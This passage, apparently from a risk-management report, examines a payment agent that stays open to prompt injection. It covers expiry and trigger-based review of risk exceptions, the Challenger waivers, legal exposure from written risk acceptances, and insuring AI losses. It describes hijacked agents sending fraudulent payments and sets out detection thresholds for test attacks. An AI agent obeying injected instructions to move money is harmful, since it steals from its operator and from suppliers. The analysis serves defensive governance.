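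Such an entry is more useful to a customer than a general warning that AI makes mistakes, because the customer can copy it into its own register. The entry doesn't show that Google had accepted the risk, since Google may have been working on a fix that was late. Refusing to pay for duplicates is also reasonable, but when the known issue is as broad as "prompt injection", a researcher who finds a much more effective version of the attack may expect no reward and never report it.

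### An end date for a flaw that does not end

Exception registers were designed for temporary problems. A company might run an old server for six months while it waits for a replacement, and the exception ends when the new server arrives. The payment agent, however, will almost certainly still be open to prompt injection when its exception ends on 31 May 2027. If that date means the problem will be fixed by then, it is already wrong when Ruiz signs the exception.

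It makes more sense to treat an expiry date as a limit on the age of the evidence. What the company knows about the flaw goes out of date as attackers improve, staff leave and the agent gets new tasks, so someone has to decide again, using new tests, whether to accept the risk.

An expiry date alone can leave a changed model unreviewed for months. Suppose the company reviews the exception every six months and the vendor changes the model at a random time. On average, three months will pass before the next review. If 10% of attacks succeed against the new model instead of 2%, the company can expect about one extra theft in that time. It should therefore also renew by trigger, reopening the decision whenever something important changes.

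| Trigger | Example for the payment agent | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | It can now edit suppliers' bank details | New acceptance before the tool goes live |
| New data | It starts reading staff expense claims | Reassess who could be harmed |
| Model change | The vendor replaces the model | A person approves every payment until tests finish |
| Incident | A reviewer catches a fraudulent payment | Find out how the attack worked and recheck the estimate |
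| Changed attack success rate | Four of 50 weekly test attacks succeed | Repeat the full test of 500 attacks |

Some changes don't need a review. FedRAMP distinguishes "transformative" changes, which are likely to affect existing risk decisions and need an in-depth assessment, from "adaptive" changes, which don't need one. Adding a payment tool to an agent is clearly transformative, while moving its logs to cheaper storage is probably adaptive.

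The threshold in the last row is a compromise between false alarms and missed increases. If the true success rate is still 2%, four or more of the 50 attacks will succeed in about 1.8% of weeks, causing roughly one false alarm a year. The company can afford that at about $800 per retest. If the rate rises to 10%, the weekly test will detect the change three times out of four. If it only doubles to 4%, the test will detect the change in about 14% of weeks, so detection would take seven weeks on average.

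Triggers work only if someone notices them. A manager may not think of a new mailbox as new data, for example. Attackers can also improve while nothing at the company changes. The company therefore needs both triggers for the changes it can see and an expiry date for the rest.

### Adding up the exceptions

Suppose the company has 20 agents like this one, each with its own entry. Assume for simplicity that reviewers catch every large fraud, so each agent is expected to lose $4,000 a year. Each loss is well below the company's $25,000 tolerance for payment fraud, so a manager who approves entries one at a time could accept all 20 without seeing that they total $80,000, more than three times the tolerance.

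The total also doesn't show how widely the losses could vary. The earlier assumption was that half of all agents never yield to an attack and the other half yield 4% of the time. If the 20 agents ran on 20 unrelated models, about ten would be weak, and the company could expect around 20 thefts a year. If they all run on one model, and the weakness lies in the model, then either all of them are weak or none are. The average is still 20 thefts a year, but the company is equally likely to have none or about 40, and 40 would cost $160,000. Companies that use the same vendor share this risk, which is mainly a concern for insurers.

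Shared credentials can increase the loss from a single hijack. Each agent may send at most $4,000 without approval. But if all 20 use one payment login, and the software cannot tell which agent is making a request, a thief who hijacks one agent may be able to use all 20 allowances and take $80,000. With 20 hijacks a year, the worst case is a loss of $1.6 million, not far below the $2 million the company could survive losing. None of the 20 register entries contains that figure, because each assesses one agent in isolation.

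The company can fix much of this cheaply by giving each agent its own login and setting one cap for all of them. It should also group the register by shared model and shared credentials, and make someone responsible for each group's total. FedRAMP already adds up some risk this way. Its impact rating covers all the agencies that use a service, so a flaw rates 3 if it would disrupt one agency's work and 4 if it would disrupt several.

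### What auditors find after the date passes

Auditors have rarely published counts of individual exceptions that expired. The closest evidence comes from inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies, who have counted expired authorizations for whole systems. Most of these figures are about a decade old, and they show that an expiry date can easily pass without effect.

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found 136 programs, some classified secret or top secret, running on expired authorizations, according to Federal News Network. In an audit for fiscal year 2016, the same office found 79 unclassified systems with expired authorizations, HSToday reported. The two counts cover different sets of systems, so they don't show an improvement. At the State Department, auditors found expired authorizations for four of the six systems in an office that runs personnel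 systems, according to MeriTalk.

In April 2015, the chief information officer of the Office of Personnel Management extended all the agency's authorizations that had expired or would expire through fiscal 2016, arguing that this would streamline the process after a large modernisation project. FedScoop's *Audit*, a news report on a later review, reports that the extension effectively stopped authorization work at the agency and that the inspector general warned of "extreme risk" from neglecting security controls.

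These systems kept running after their authorizations expired, which is the main problem with an end date that nothing enforces. The company could avoid this by setting the payment agent's login to expire on the same day as Ruiz's acceptance. If nobody renewed the acceptance, the agent could still read invoices and prepare payments, but a person would have to send them, which would be inconvenient enough for someone to notice. An expiring login would not prevent a bulk extension like the one in 2015, so the software should also require a new test result before it renews a login.

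### The O-ring waivers

The best-documented case of an organization repeatedly accepting a known risk ended on 28 January 1986, when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch and all seven crew members died. Hot gas had escaped past the two rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident traced the decisions to accept this risk back almost a decade.

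The designers expected no hot gas to touch the rings. In 1977, a test showed that pressure made the joint open slightly when it should have closed, and a NASA engineer wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Gas first damaged a ring in flight in November 1981. A year later, NASA concluded that it could not rely on the second ring as a backup. NASA's rules required one, so an official signed a waiver on 28 March 1983, days before the next launch. He later told the commission that the booster had seemed one of the "least worrisome" parts of the programme.

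A waiver was not unusual in itself. As the Presidential Commission explains elsewhere in its report, any component without the required protection against a single failure needed one. What changed afterwards was the amount of damage that NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, considered acceptable:

1. After damage on a flight in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA accepted further erosion on a margin of about 5%.
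2. In January 1985, on the coldest launch until then, gas got past the first ring in several joints. Thiokol's 18-page analysis mentioned low temperature. By the time it reached the top-level review, it was a single page that did not.
3. In June 1985, inspectors found that a ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum, and had never sealed. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a "launch constraint", which meant that each later flight needed a reason to go ahead.
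4. Mulloy then waived his own constraint for six flights in a row. Top officials were not told that it existed.
5. On 23 January 1986, staff marked the problem as closed in the tracking system. Mulloy called this an error. Challenger flew five days later with no record of a waiver or even of the constraint.

One of the safeguards on the space shuttle's boosters made their joints less reliable. NASA used compressed air to test the O-rings that sealed the joints between booster segments, and raised the pressure to make sure the test worked. The air blew holes in the putty that protected the rings. The joints had shown one problem in the first nine flights, but after the increase, more than half of all missions had one. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, both knew about the connection and kept the higher pressure.

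Thiokol had asked NASA to close the problem while its own engineers were still trying to solve it. When the commission asked Brian Russell, the Thiokol manager who wrote the request, why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Someone at NASA had wanted the old entries off the list. Managers who judge a register by its number of open entries likewise encourage staff to close entries before the problems are solved.

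The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the wider pattern the "normalization of deviance" in her 1996 book on the Challenger accident. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes it as the process by which departures from norms, such as safety rules, become ingrained in an organization. Vaughan's later comparison with the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia, *System Effects*, found much the same history. Foam had struck the shuttle on earlier flights that returned safely, and engineers had come to see the foam as normal.

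The commission mostly blamed managers who failed to pass on bad news. Vaughan argues that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem, but that senior reviewers ratified the project teams' conclusions because they depended on those teams for evidence. The commission's explanation implies that a company mainly needs to get its exceptions in front of senior people. That isn't enough if Vaughan is right, because the summaries come from the people who want the agent to run. Vaughan's explanation seems the better guide for a register, and it is another reason to let the testers write the evidence.

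### Hindsight, and the comparison with AI

Any waiver that preceded a disaster can easily look reckless in hindsight. NASA had many risky components and many waivers, and the waivers that turned out well get less attention. Vaughan's study of Challenger was retrospective, as she says in ASA Culture Section's *four questions for diane vaughan* (2018), and she accepts much of the objection to judging waivers in hindsight. She writes that the warnings seemed mixed, weak or routine because of their frequency to the engineers at the time, and looked like clear signals of danger only afterwards.

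The objection holds for the 1983 waiver, which a sensible official could have signed, but it is much weaker for the summer of 1985. NASA had a written maximum of 0.090 inches and a measurement of 0.171, so anyone could see before the Challenger accident that the calculation had failed. Managers blamed a faulty leak check on that joint and carried on. They may have been right, but they kept relying on similar calculations for the joints between booster segments, one of which failed on Challenger.

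The safe flights were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. Even if every flight had carried the same risk, that record would have been compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 12% per flight. But the risk varied with temperature. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. The joints were at 31°F when Challenger launched. The night before, managers had compared temperatures only among the flights with damage, which hid the pattern.

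Rehberger's December 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, applied Vaughan's idea to AI. Willison (2025) recommended it because it addressed his own worry that nobody will take prompt injection seriously until it causes a spectacular loss. A manager at the payment company could easily take a year without a theft as proof that the approvals are a waste of money, but the company has a 36% chance of such a year even if its estimate is exactly right.

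NASA could have redesigned the joint. By August 1985, Thiokol had listed 43 possible designs for the joints between booster segments alone. The payment company cannot redesign its vendor's model, so renewing the exception every year isn't deviance in itself. It becomes deviance if the company keeps adjusting what it will tolerate to match recent events. Suppose three thefts involving the agent occur by May, one more than predicted in the register, and Ruiz decides it was an unlucky spring. She may be right, but she should have to write down why next to the number she signed in December, and somebody else should read her explanation before she renews the exception.

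## What a written acceptance does in court

If the payment agent harms someone who then sues, that person's lawyers will ask for the memo Ana Ruiz signed and for anything she later wrote about it. In US civil cases each side must hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery. That gives companies a reason not to write risks down, and the argument goes like this:

1. A signed acceptance proves that the company knew about the risk.
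2. Proof of knowledge helps a court find the company negligent, or award punitive damages, which punish the company on top of compensating the victim.
3. So the company does better to write nothing.

The first premise is true, and the second is only partly true. The conclusion depends on the assumption that a company without a memo has no other record of what it knew. The law varies by country and, within the US, by state.

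### Negligence without knowledge

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. A court asks what a reasonable company would have done, so it counts risks the company should have known about as well as those it knew about. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), US appeals judge Learned Hand held a tug owner liable after two tugs lost their barges in a gale because they had no working radio to receive the storm warnings. Most tug owners supplied no radios at the time, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

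A company that connects an agent to its bank account in late 2026 is in a weaker position than the tug owner, because the NCSC and OpenAI both warned publicly in December 2025 that prompt injection may never go away. If the company has no memo, its lawyers can argue only that it overlooked a published flaw, which is close to admitting negligence.

Knowledge matters much more for punitive damages. Many US states allow them only for something like conscious disregard of other people's safety or rights, and a company can't consciously disregard a danger it doesn't know about. This gives the argument for silence some force. But courts can treat deliberate avoidance of a fact as knowledge of it, so a defence of ignorance works best for companies that didn't deliberately avoid finding out.

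### The Learned Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand considered a barge that had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was away. He expressed negligence as a comparison. If a precaution costs *B*, the harm has probability *P*, and the loss would be *L*, then failing to take the precaution is negligent when

*B* < *P* × *L*.

This is the plain cost test, with *P* × *L* as the expected loss that the precaution removes.

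The formula matters for the suppliers' losses but has little bearing on the $40,000 thefts, because the company can't sue itself over its own money. In the earlier illustration, each hijack also costs suppliers $10,000, a loss the company could prevent for $6,000 a year by hiding supplier records from the agent. With 50 attempts a year, the formula's result depends on the attack success rate.

| Attack success rate | Suppliers' expected loss per year | Negligent to refuse the $6,000 safeguard? |
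|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $500 | No |
| 1% | $5,000 | No |
| 2% | $10,000 | Yes |
| 3.7% | $18,500 | Yes |
| 12.80% | $64,000 | Yes |

The break-even rate is 1.2%. The tests in Ruiz's memo gave a rate of 2%, within a range of about 1% to 3.7%. A supplier's lawyer would quote the 2%, and the company's lawyer would have to argue that the true rate is at the bottom of the range.

If Ruiz had refused the $6,000 safeguard in writing, her memo would have given the supplier nearly all the evidence it needed to win. In the memo she actually signed, she refused a different safeguard, which would cost $20,000 a year to save about $4,000, and that comparison is a good defence under Hand's formula. A written acceptance therefore hurts a company most when the decision was bad.

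But judges rarely give juries the formula. They usually tell jurors to decide whether the defendant took reasonable care. Jurors may also find the arithmetic itself offensive.

### How jurors treat a company that did the sums

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after passengers in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu suffered severe burns. GM had analysed the risk of fires and the cost of design changes. In another case, a jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler after a six-year-old boy died when a minivan's rear door opened in a crash. A stronger latch would have cost $100,000 for tooling plus 50 cents per vehicle. The economist W. Kip Viscusi suggests in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) that jurors in such cases probably compare the 50 cents with one identifiable death and ignore how unlikely the accident was.

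Viscusi tested this on almost 500 people eligible for jury service. Each considered a car accident for which the victims blamed the manufacturer. In some versions the company had compared the cost of a safety improvement with the risk it would remove and decided against the improvement. The versions also differed in the value the company had placed on a life.

Jurors awarded punitive damages more often when the company had done the analysis, even when its method matched the one government regulators use. The awards were also larger when the company had placed a higher value on safety, apparently because jurors used that value as an anchor, a starting number from which they worked out the penalty.

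This is the best evidence for writing nothing. *Punitive Damages* (Viscusi, 2002) found the penalty again, and the size of the awards depended on how the company presented its analysis at trial. Model instructions meant to guide jurors to efficient awards didn't help. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that state judges made fewer errors about risk than jurors did and were less inclined to expect zero risk. A company whose contracts send disputes to a judge or an arbitrator may therefore have less to fear from its memo.

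The result calls for caution because Viscusi ran the follow-up himself and people filling in a questionnaire don't hear days of testimony. But deliberation may not correct the bias, since awards in mock-jury experiments have tended to grow after discussion. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert attacked a related study in which Hastie and Viscusi argued that hindsight makes juries poor at setting punitive damages. Lempert didn't think the evidence justified changing the law.

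Courts also often reduce or overturn jury awards. The trial judge cut the GM award to about $1.1 billion, and a federal appeals court threw out the Chrysler verdict in 2001. A company that plans around the juries' original figures will overestimate what a memo can cost it.

More importantly, these cases involved death or severe injury. Jurors may well react differently to a finance director who weighed $20,000 against $4,000 of her own company's money. A hospital has much more reason to worry if its agent could alter a prescription.

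### The Ford Pinto memo

MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, replied to Viscusi that the result should surprise nobody after the controversy over the Ford Pinto. He repeated the popular story, in which Ford used a cost-benefit analysis to reject an $11 safety change to the car. The memo existed, but most of that story is wrong:

- Ford employees wrote the memo in 1973, about three years after the Pinto went on sale, so it can't have determined the original design.
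- They wrote it for the federal safety regulator, which had proposed a new rule.
- It concerned fuel leaks in rollovers. The Pinto's notorious fires followed rear-end collisions.
- It covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks from all manufacturers.
- The figure of $200,000 per death came from the regulator. It was an estimate of the cost to society, not of what Ford would pay in lawsuits.

The memo compared a cost of $137 million with benefits of $49.5 million, but Ford did badly in court for other reasons. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages after hearing about Ford's own crash tests and the cheap improvements the company hadn't made. The judge reduced the award to $3.5 million.

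Few people who know the story have read the memo, and Ford never managed to correct the story. The company with the payment agent can make its own memo harder to misread by stating in the first lines which system the memo covers and whose losses it includes.

### SolarWinds and the risk acceptance form

Prosecutors and regulators have rarely used a document called a risk acceptance as evidence. The best-known example involves SolarWinds, which sells network-monitoring software to businesses and governments. Attackers broke into its systems and hid malicious code in its main product, Orion, which went out to about 18,000 customers. In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what public companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, for fraud.

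According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2023), SolarWinds used Risk Acceptance Forms for risks outside its "standard guidelines". Brown was one of a small group who could approve them. In September 2020 an engineering manager used one to ask him and others to accept "the risk of legacy issues in the Orion Platform". The manager's reason was that security issues had "outstripped the capacity of Engineering teams to resolve".

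The SEC used the form to show what people inside SolarWinds knew while the company gave investors only general warnings about cyberattacks. It didn't argue that accepting the risk was itself illegal. The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024) listed the form among signs that SolarWinds had more security problems than it could fix. To show that Brown knew of the risk, it mattered only that he had received the form, whether or not he approved it, so an executive can't avoid such a claim by leaving the form unsigned.

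The form was also a poor acceptance. Managers were supposed to accept an open-ended class of flaws because nobody had time to fix them. Ruiz's memo is limited to specific flaws, and lack of time is not the reason for accepting them.

Without the form, the SEC would still have had plenty of evidence. It quoted an engineer who complained that SolarWinds was finding vulnerabilities faster than it fixed them, and an employee who called the products "riddled" with them. Another employee allegedly told a customer that SolarWinds had seen no similar attack, then messaged a colleague, "Well I just lied." These messages look worse than the form. Staff who know about a serious flaw will talk about it, so a company that bans formal records will probably leave its lawyers with only informal messages like these.

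In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. He found the company's risk warnings to investors adequate, and noted that describing a weakness in too much detail can help attackers. He let the SEC proceed with its claim that a Security Statement on the company's website misled investors about passwords and access controls. That claim relied on differences between what SolarWinds told the public and what its staff wrote to each other.

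The case never went to trial. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) reports that the parties told the court on 2 July 2025 that they had a settlement in principle. On 20 November the SEC and the defendants agreed to dismiss the case with prejudice, so the SEC can't bring the same claims again. The SEC's announcement, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), describes the dismissal as an exercise of discretion that doesn't necessarily reflect the agency's position on other cases. The dismissal therefore gives other companies no assurance that a regulator won't use their risk acceptance forms against them.

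Industry leaders had feared that the SEC would "weaponize" honest internal assessments and discourage security chiefs from documenting flaws, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. That fear was reasonable in 2023, but the 2024 ruling suggests a narrower precaution, keeping public statements consistent with private ones. A company that has accepted the risk of prompt injection in a memo shouldn't tell its suppliers that the agent is secure against fraudulent emails.

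### Who answers for an AI system

Companies can't avoid the problem by blaming the AI system. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot incorrectly answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline refused to refund the difference.

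In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

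To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada failed to take reasonable care, but not that it knew the chatbot was wrong. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot. It mainly argued that the correct policy appeared on another page, which the chatbot had linked to. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. A record of regular accuracy tests might not have changed the result, but it would have given Air Canada some evidence of care.

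*Moffatt* is a decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and doesn't bind other courts. But a company would find it hard to avoid the tribunal's reasoning if its AI agent paid the wrong person or gave a supplier false information.

A company's knowledge of a defect has mattered more in recent American cases. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son's death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the case proceed, including a claim that Google had assisted Character Technologies. The judge allowed that claim partly because Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google knew the product was defective, in part from its own earlier safety concerns about the technology. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what Google had known.

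Also in 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driving software and awarded more than $240 million, as EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) reports. About $200 million of that was punitive damages. Florida allows these for intentional misconduct or for gross negligence, which it defines as conscious disregard of, or indifference to, other people's safety. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla knew drivers were using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for.

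The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 after conversations with ChatGPT, made the stronger allegation that OpenAI had intentionally designed features to foster psychological dependency. This allegation concerns OpenAI's purpose, so an internal document about its design choices could help either side.

These cases suggest that plaintiffs will look for evidence that a developer knew about a risk in research papers, safety warnings and staff messages. A developer would create most of these whether or not it had a form for accepting risk. None of the cases depended on a signed acceptance or on prompt injection.

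### Whether silence pays

A memo accepting a known risk can make a company's legal position worse. Suppose an AI failure leads to a $200,000 claim, and a jury would add $600,000 in punitive damages if it found that the company consciously disregarded the risk.

| | Chance of paying compensation | Chance of punitive damages | Expected cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memo | 60% | 10% | $180,000 |
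| Memo | 40% | 20% | $200,000 |

In this example, the memo helps the company show care but doubles the chance of punitive damages from 10% to 20%. On balance, it raises the expected cost of each claim by $20,000. If the chance of punitive damages stayed at 10%, the memo would lower the expected cost by $40,000 per claim. The probabilities are guesses, and nobody has measured them for AI systems.

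The table leaves out the claims prevented by the work that went into the memo. To write it, the company had to test its agent and its reviewers and set a payment cap. If that work prevents more than one claim in ten, and it probably prevents far more, the company is better off even with the less favourable numbers. The company can also lose its insurance cover if staying silent leads to a false answer on an application form.

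Trying to avoid a written record is even riskier once a company has started one. A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records. If it destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, a US federal judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company.

### Privilege, warnings and contracts

Some companies hope to keep the memo secret by sending it through a lawyer. Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to get legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, so a supplier's lawyer could still ask the testers how many of their 500 attacks succeeded. Copying a lawyer on a business decision doesn't make it legal advice. After a data breach at Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers had the security firm Mandiant write a report. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank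 to hand it over because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway.

A company that withholds its memo as privileged generally can't also rely on it to show that it took care. It makes more sense for Ruiz to write an ordinary business record that she would be willing to explain to a jury, and for the company's lawyer to advise on liability in a separate letter.

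Warnings can change what users may reasonably rely on. If the company tells suppliers to confirm changes of bank details by telephone, a supplier who ignores the advice may have to share the blame for a loss. A vague notice that AI makes mistakes will probably have much less effect. A warning usually does not excuse a company that could have removed the danger cheaply. A detailed warning also proves that the company knew about the flaw, though this matters less when the people at risk knew about it too.

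Contract terms can decide which party pays. The company's contract with its model vendor might cap the vendor's liability at a year's fees, and its contracts with suppliers might cap the company's own liability. Courts enforce many such terms between businesses but often refuse to apply them to gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, and consumer law limits them further. In the UK, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. The company also has to prove what the contract says. Air Canada tried to rely on its conditions of carriage but never gave the tribunal the relevant part, so Rivers rejected the defence.

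A contract generally can't take away the rights of people who didn't agree to it. If the payment agent leaks an invoice showing the home address of a supplier's employee, a liability cap that the supplier signed probably won't stop the employee from suing.

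## Whether a known flaw can be insured

The payment company's controls have cut its expected loss from hijacks, but a bad year could still cost several times the average. An insurer could take on some of that loss for a fixed premium. But insurance is supposed to cover accidents, and Ana Ruiz has signed a memo describing the flaw as known and permanent.

### What makes a risk insurable

Insurance works by pooling risks. Suppose 1,000 firms each run an agent like this one, with reviewers who catch every large fraud, so that each firm averages one $4,000 theft a year. A single firm can't predict its losses in a given year. It loses nothing in about 36% of years, and $12,000 or more in about 8%.

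The total for all 1,000 firms is much more predictable. It averages $4 million a year. If the thefts are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from its average, is about

$4,000 × √1,000 ≈ $126,000.

That is only 3% of the total. An insurer with $4.4 million set aside for claims would run short less than once in 500 years.

A known flaw can be insured only under certain conditions. Losses have to occur by chance, because otherwise the premium just pays for them in advance. The insurer also needs to know how often losses occur and how much they cost. Across the range of success rates measured for Claude Fable 5.1, each firm's expected loss would be anywhere from $200 to $25,600 a year. Losses also have to be independent enough to average out, and the insurer has to be able to survive the largest possible total loss.

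Insurability also requires limited moral hazard, meaning that cover must not make the insured much less careful. If an insurer reimbursed every theft, the payment company could drop human approval and save $30,000 a year, but the insurer's expected payout would rise from $4,000 to $40,000. The insurer can prevent this by requiring human approval as a condition of cover or by making the company pay part of each loss.

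Insurers also worry about adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. Suppose, as before, that half of all agents never yield to an attack and the other half yield 4% of the time. With the controls in place, a weak agent costs its firm $8,000 a year on average and a strong one costs nothing. A $4,000 premium covers the average loss across both groups. But firms that test their agents and find them strong may stop buying, leaving the insurer with $8,000 of losses for every $4,000 it collects.

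### A known hazard and a known loss

Even if insurance covers only chance losses, a company can know that its agent has a permanent flaw and still suffer an accidental loss from it, because nobody knows whether a thief will exploit the flaw this year, or how often. Fire insurance works the same way, since owners of wooden houses can buy it although everyone knows that wood burns.

A known flaw is a hazard, a condition that makes a loss more likely. US courts distinguish hazards from losses through the known-loss rule, which bars coverage for a loss that has already happened, is under way or is substantially certain. The ALI Adviser gives the classic example of a homeowner who calls his agent for flood insurance while water from a burst pipe rises around his ankles. Norton Rose Fulbright explains that under New York law, the rule doesn't apply to a buyer who knows only of a risk of loss.

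In a 2021 Montana case, an insurer argued that the state had known about asbestos-related conditions at a mine before its policy began. LexBlog reports that the court rejected the argument because the state had not even suspected that a loss was substantially certain.

Other courts have been stricter. PropertyCasualty360 (2014) describes a company whose arsenic pollution led to large clean-up costs decades later. Those losses weren't inevitable when the company bought its policies, but a plurality of the court ruled against it because it knew, or should have known, that they were likely. In the Wisconsin case *State v. Hydrite Chemical Co*, Vergeront (2005) asked whether the buyer knew of a "substantial probability" of liability. That test was for excess policies, which pay only after other cover runs out.

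Ruiz's memo looks worse under these tests than under New York's, because it predicts one theft a year, which implies a 64% chance of at least one. But the arsenic had already harmed people, and the company had paid some of their medical bills. A payment company that has never had a theft is in a much better position.

Insurers also write their own versions of the rule into policies. In the 1995 *Montrose* case, California's supreme court held that damage was not a known loss until a court had established the policyholder's liability for it, according to IRMI's *Montrose doctrine*. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard US policy wording, responded by amending its general liability form (PropertyCasualty360, 2020). The form now excludes damage that the policyholder knew had occurred, even in part, before the cover began.

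Even this wording applies to damage, not to defects that might cause it. Claims Journal's *Some Knowledge Isn't Enough to Trigger Known-Loss Exclusion* (2016) describes a contractor who knew before he bought his policy that masonry he had installed was cracked. A federal appeals court held that knowing about the cracks did not mean he knew about damage to the nearby deck posts.

Professional and cyber policies often contain a prior-knowledge exclusion, which typically denies coverage for claims from an incident that the policyholder knew about before a set date and could have expected to lead to a claim. If the company learned in March that the payment agent had leaked invoices and bought a policy in April, the exclusion could apply to a supplier's claim in May. Knowing only that agents can be hijacked shouldn't trigger the exclusion, but it might if the wording broadly covers any known "circumstance".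 The company should ask the insurer to confirm in writing that the flaw itself doesn't count as one.

Showing the insurer the memo also helps, because some courts don't let an insurer rely on the known-loss rule if it also knew about the loss (Claims Journal, 2014).

The sceptic's argument gets stronger as thefts become more frequent. At a 12.80% success rate, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 99.9%, which is substantially certain. The company can deal with this by paying for routine thefts itself and insuring only against years with unusually many. If it covered the first $12,000 of losses each year, the insurer would pay nothing until the fourth theft. At a 2% success rate, a fourth theft occurs in about 1.8% of years.

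### Berliner's criteria and generative AI

Insurers often judge new risks by criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists eight criteria and combines them into six. *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) lists nine because it counts legal restrictions separately from public policy.

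*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) applies all nine to generative AI. It was published by the Geneva Association, a research body whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies. The table compares its findings with those for the payment agent after controls.

| Criterion | Requirement | Generative AI in general | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Independent, predictable losses | Hard to assess without systematic validation | Thefts occur by chance, but firms share models |
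| Maximum loss | Manageable | Could be massive | A cap limits each theft to $4,000 |
| Average loss | Moderate | Potentially high | $4,000 |
| Loss exposure | Enough events | Too little data now, enough in the medium term | About one theft a year per firm |
| Information asymmetry | Moral hazard and adverse selection not excessive | Insurers struggle to verify how firms manage the risk | The firm knows its test results; the insurer may not |
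| Premium | Covers costs and is affordable | May be too high for small firms | Depends on a poorly known success rate |
| Cover limits | Acceptable to buyers | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits | A low limit is enough |
| Public policy | Fits society's values | Harmful or biased content may conflict with them | Cover for theft is ordinary |
| Legal restrictions | The law allows cover | Relevant laws are still changing | No obvious obstacle |

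*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts three failed criteria, five under strain and one met in the Geneva Association's assessment. Two of the failures are maximum loss and information asymmetry. CSIS gives the third as average loss in one passage and loss frequency in another. Average loss seems more likely, because Jia and colleagues expect losses to become frequent enough in the medium term.

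Jia and colleagues call their ratings subjective, and generative AI is too broad a category for a single rating to mean much for any one use. For example, a wrong medical diagnosis and a $4,000 theft have very different maximum losses. The payment agent does better than generative AI on most criteria because the company has capped what the agent can lose. Its weak points are the shared model, the uncertain success rate and what the insurer can't see.

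The Geneva Association surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in February 2025, 100 in each of China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. More than 90% wanted cover for generative AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Among firms with up to 20 employees, fewer than 40% would pay that much.

These figures probably overstate demand. Respondents already used generative AI and had bought insurance within the past three years, and saying they would pay did not commit them to buying. Jia and colleagues call the willingness to pay surprisingly high and advise caution. Firms that had suffered severe AI failures wanted cover more than other firms did, which suggests adverse selection. More than 60% of medium and large firms also believed that their current policies already covered generative AI risks.

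### What insurers advertise

Leung and colleagues examined what insurers had said publicly by May 2026. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products: 14 that advertise AI cover, six ordinary types of policy, such as cyber and crime insurance, and six sets of AI exclusions. Three people independently assigned each of the 1,430 combinations one of four codes:

- *Affirmative*: public material names the threat or describes a cause of loss that captures it.
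- *Silent*: the product neither expressly covers nor excludes the threat.
- *Excluded*: the product expressly removes the threat from cover.
- *No position*: the product doesn't address the threat, or there is too little evidence to tell.

The coders used four rules to settle unclear cases. They marked a threat affirmative if a product page named it or used a general phrase that plausibly included it, such as "AI agent failure", even if they had not seen the policy. They counted an exclusion even if the underlying policy would otherwise have paid. They marked a claim silent if only one press report supported it. When they still disagreed after discussion, they chose the more conservative code.

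| Code | Combinations | Share of all | Share without "no position" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
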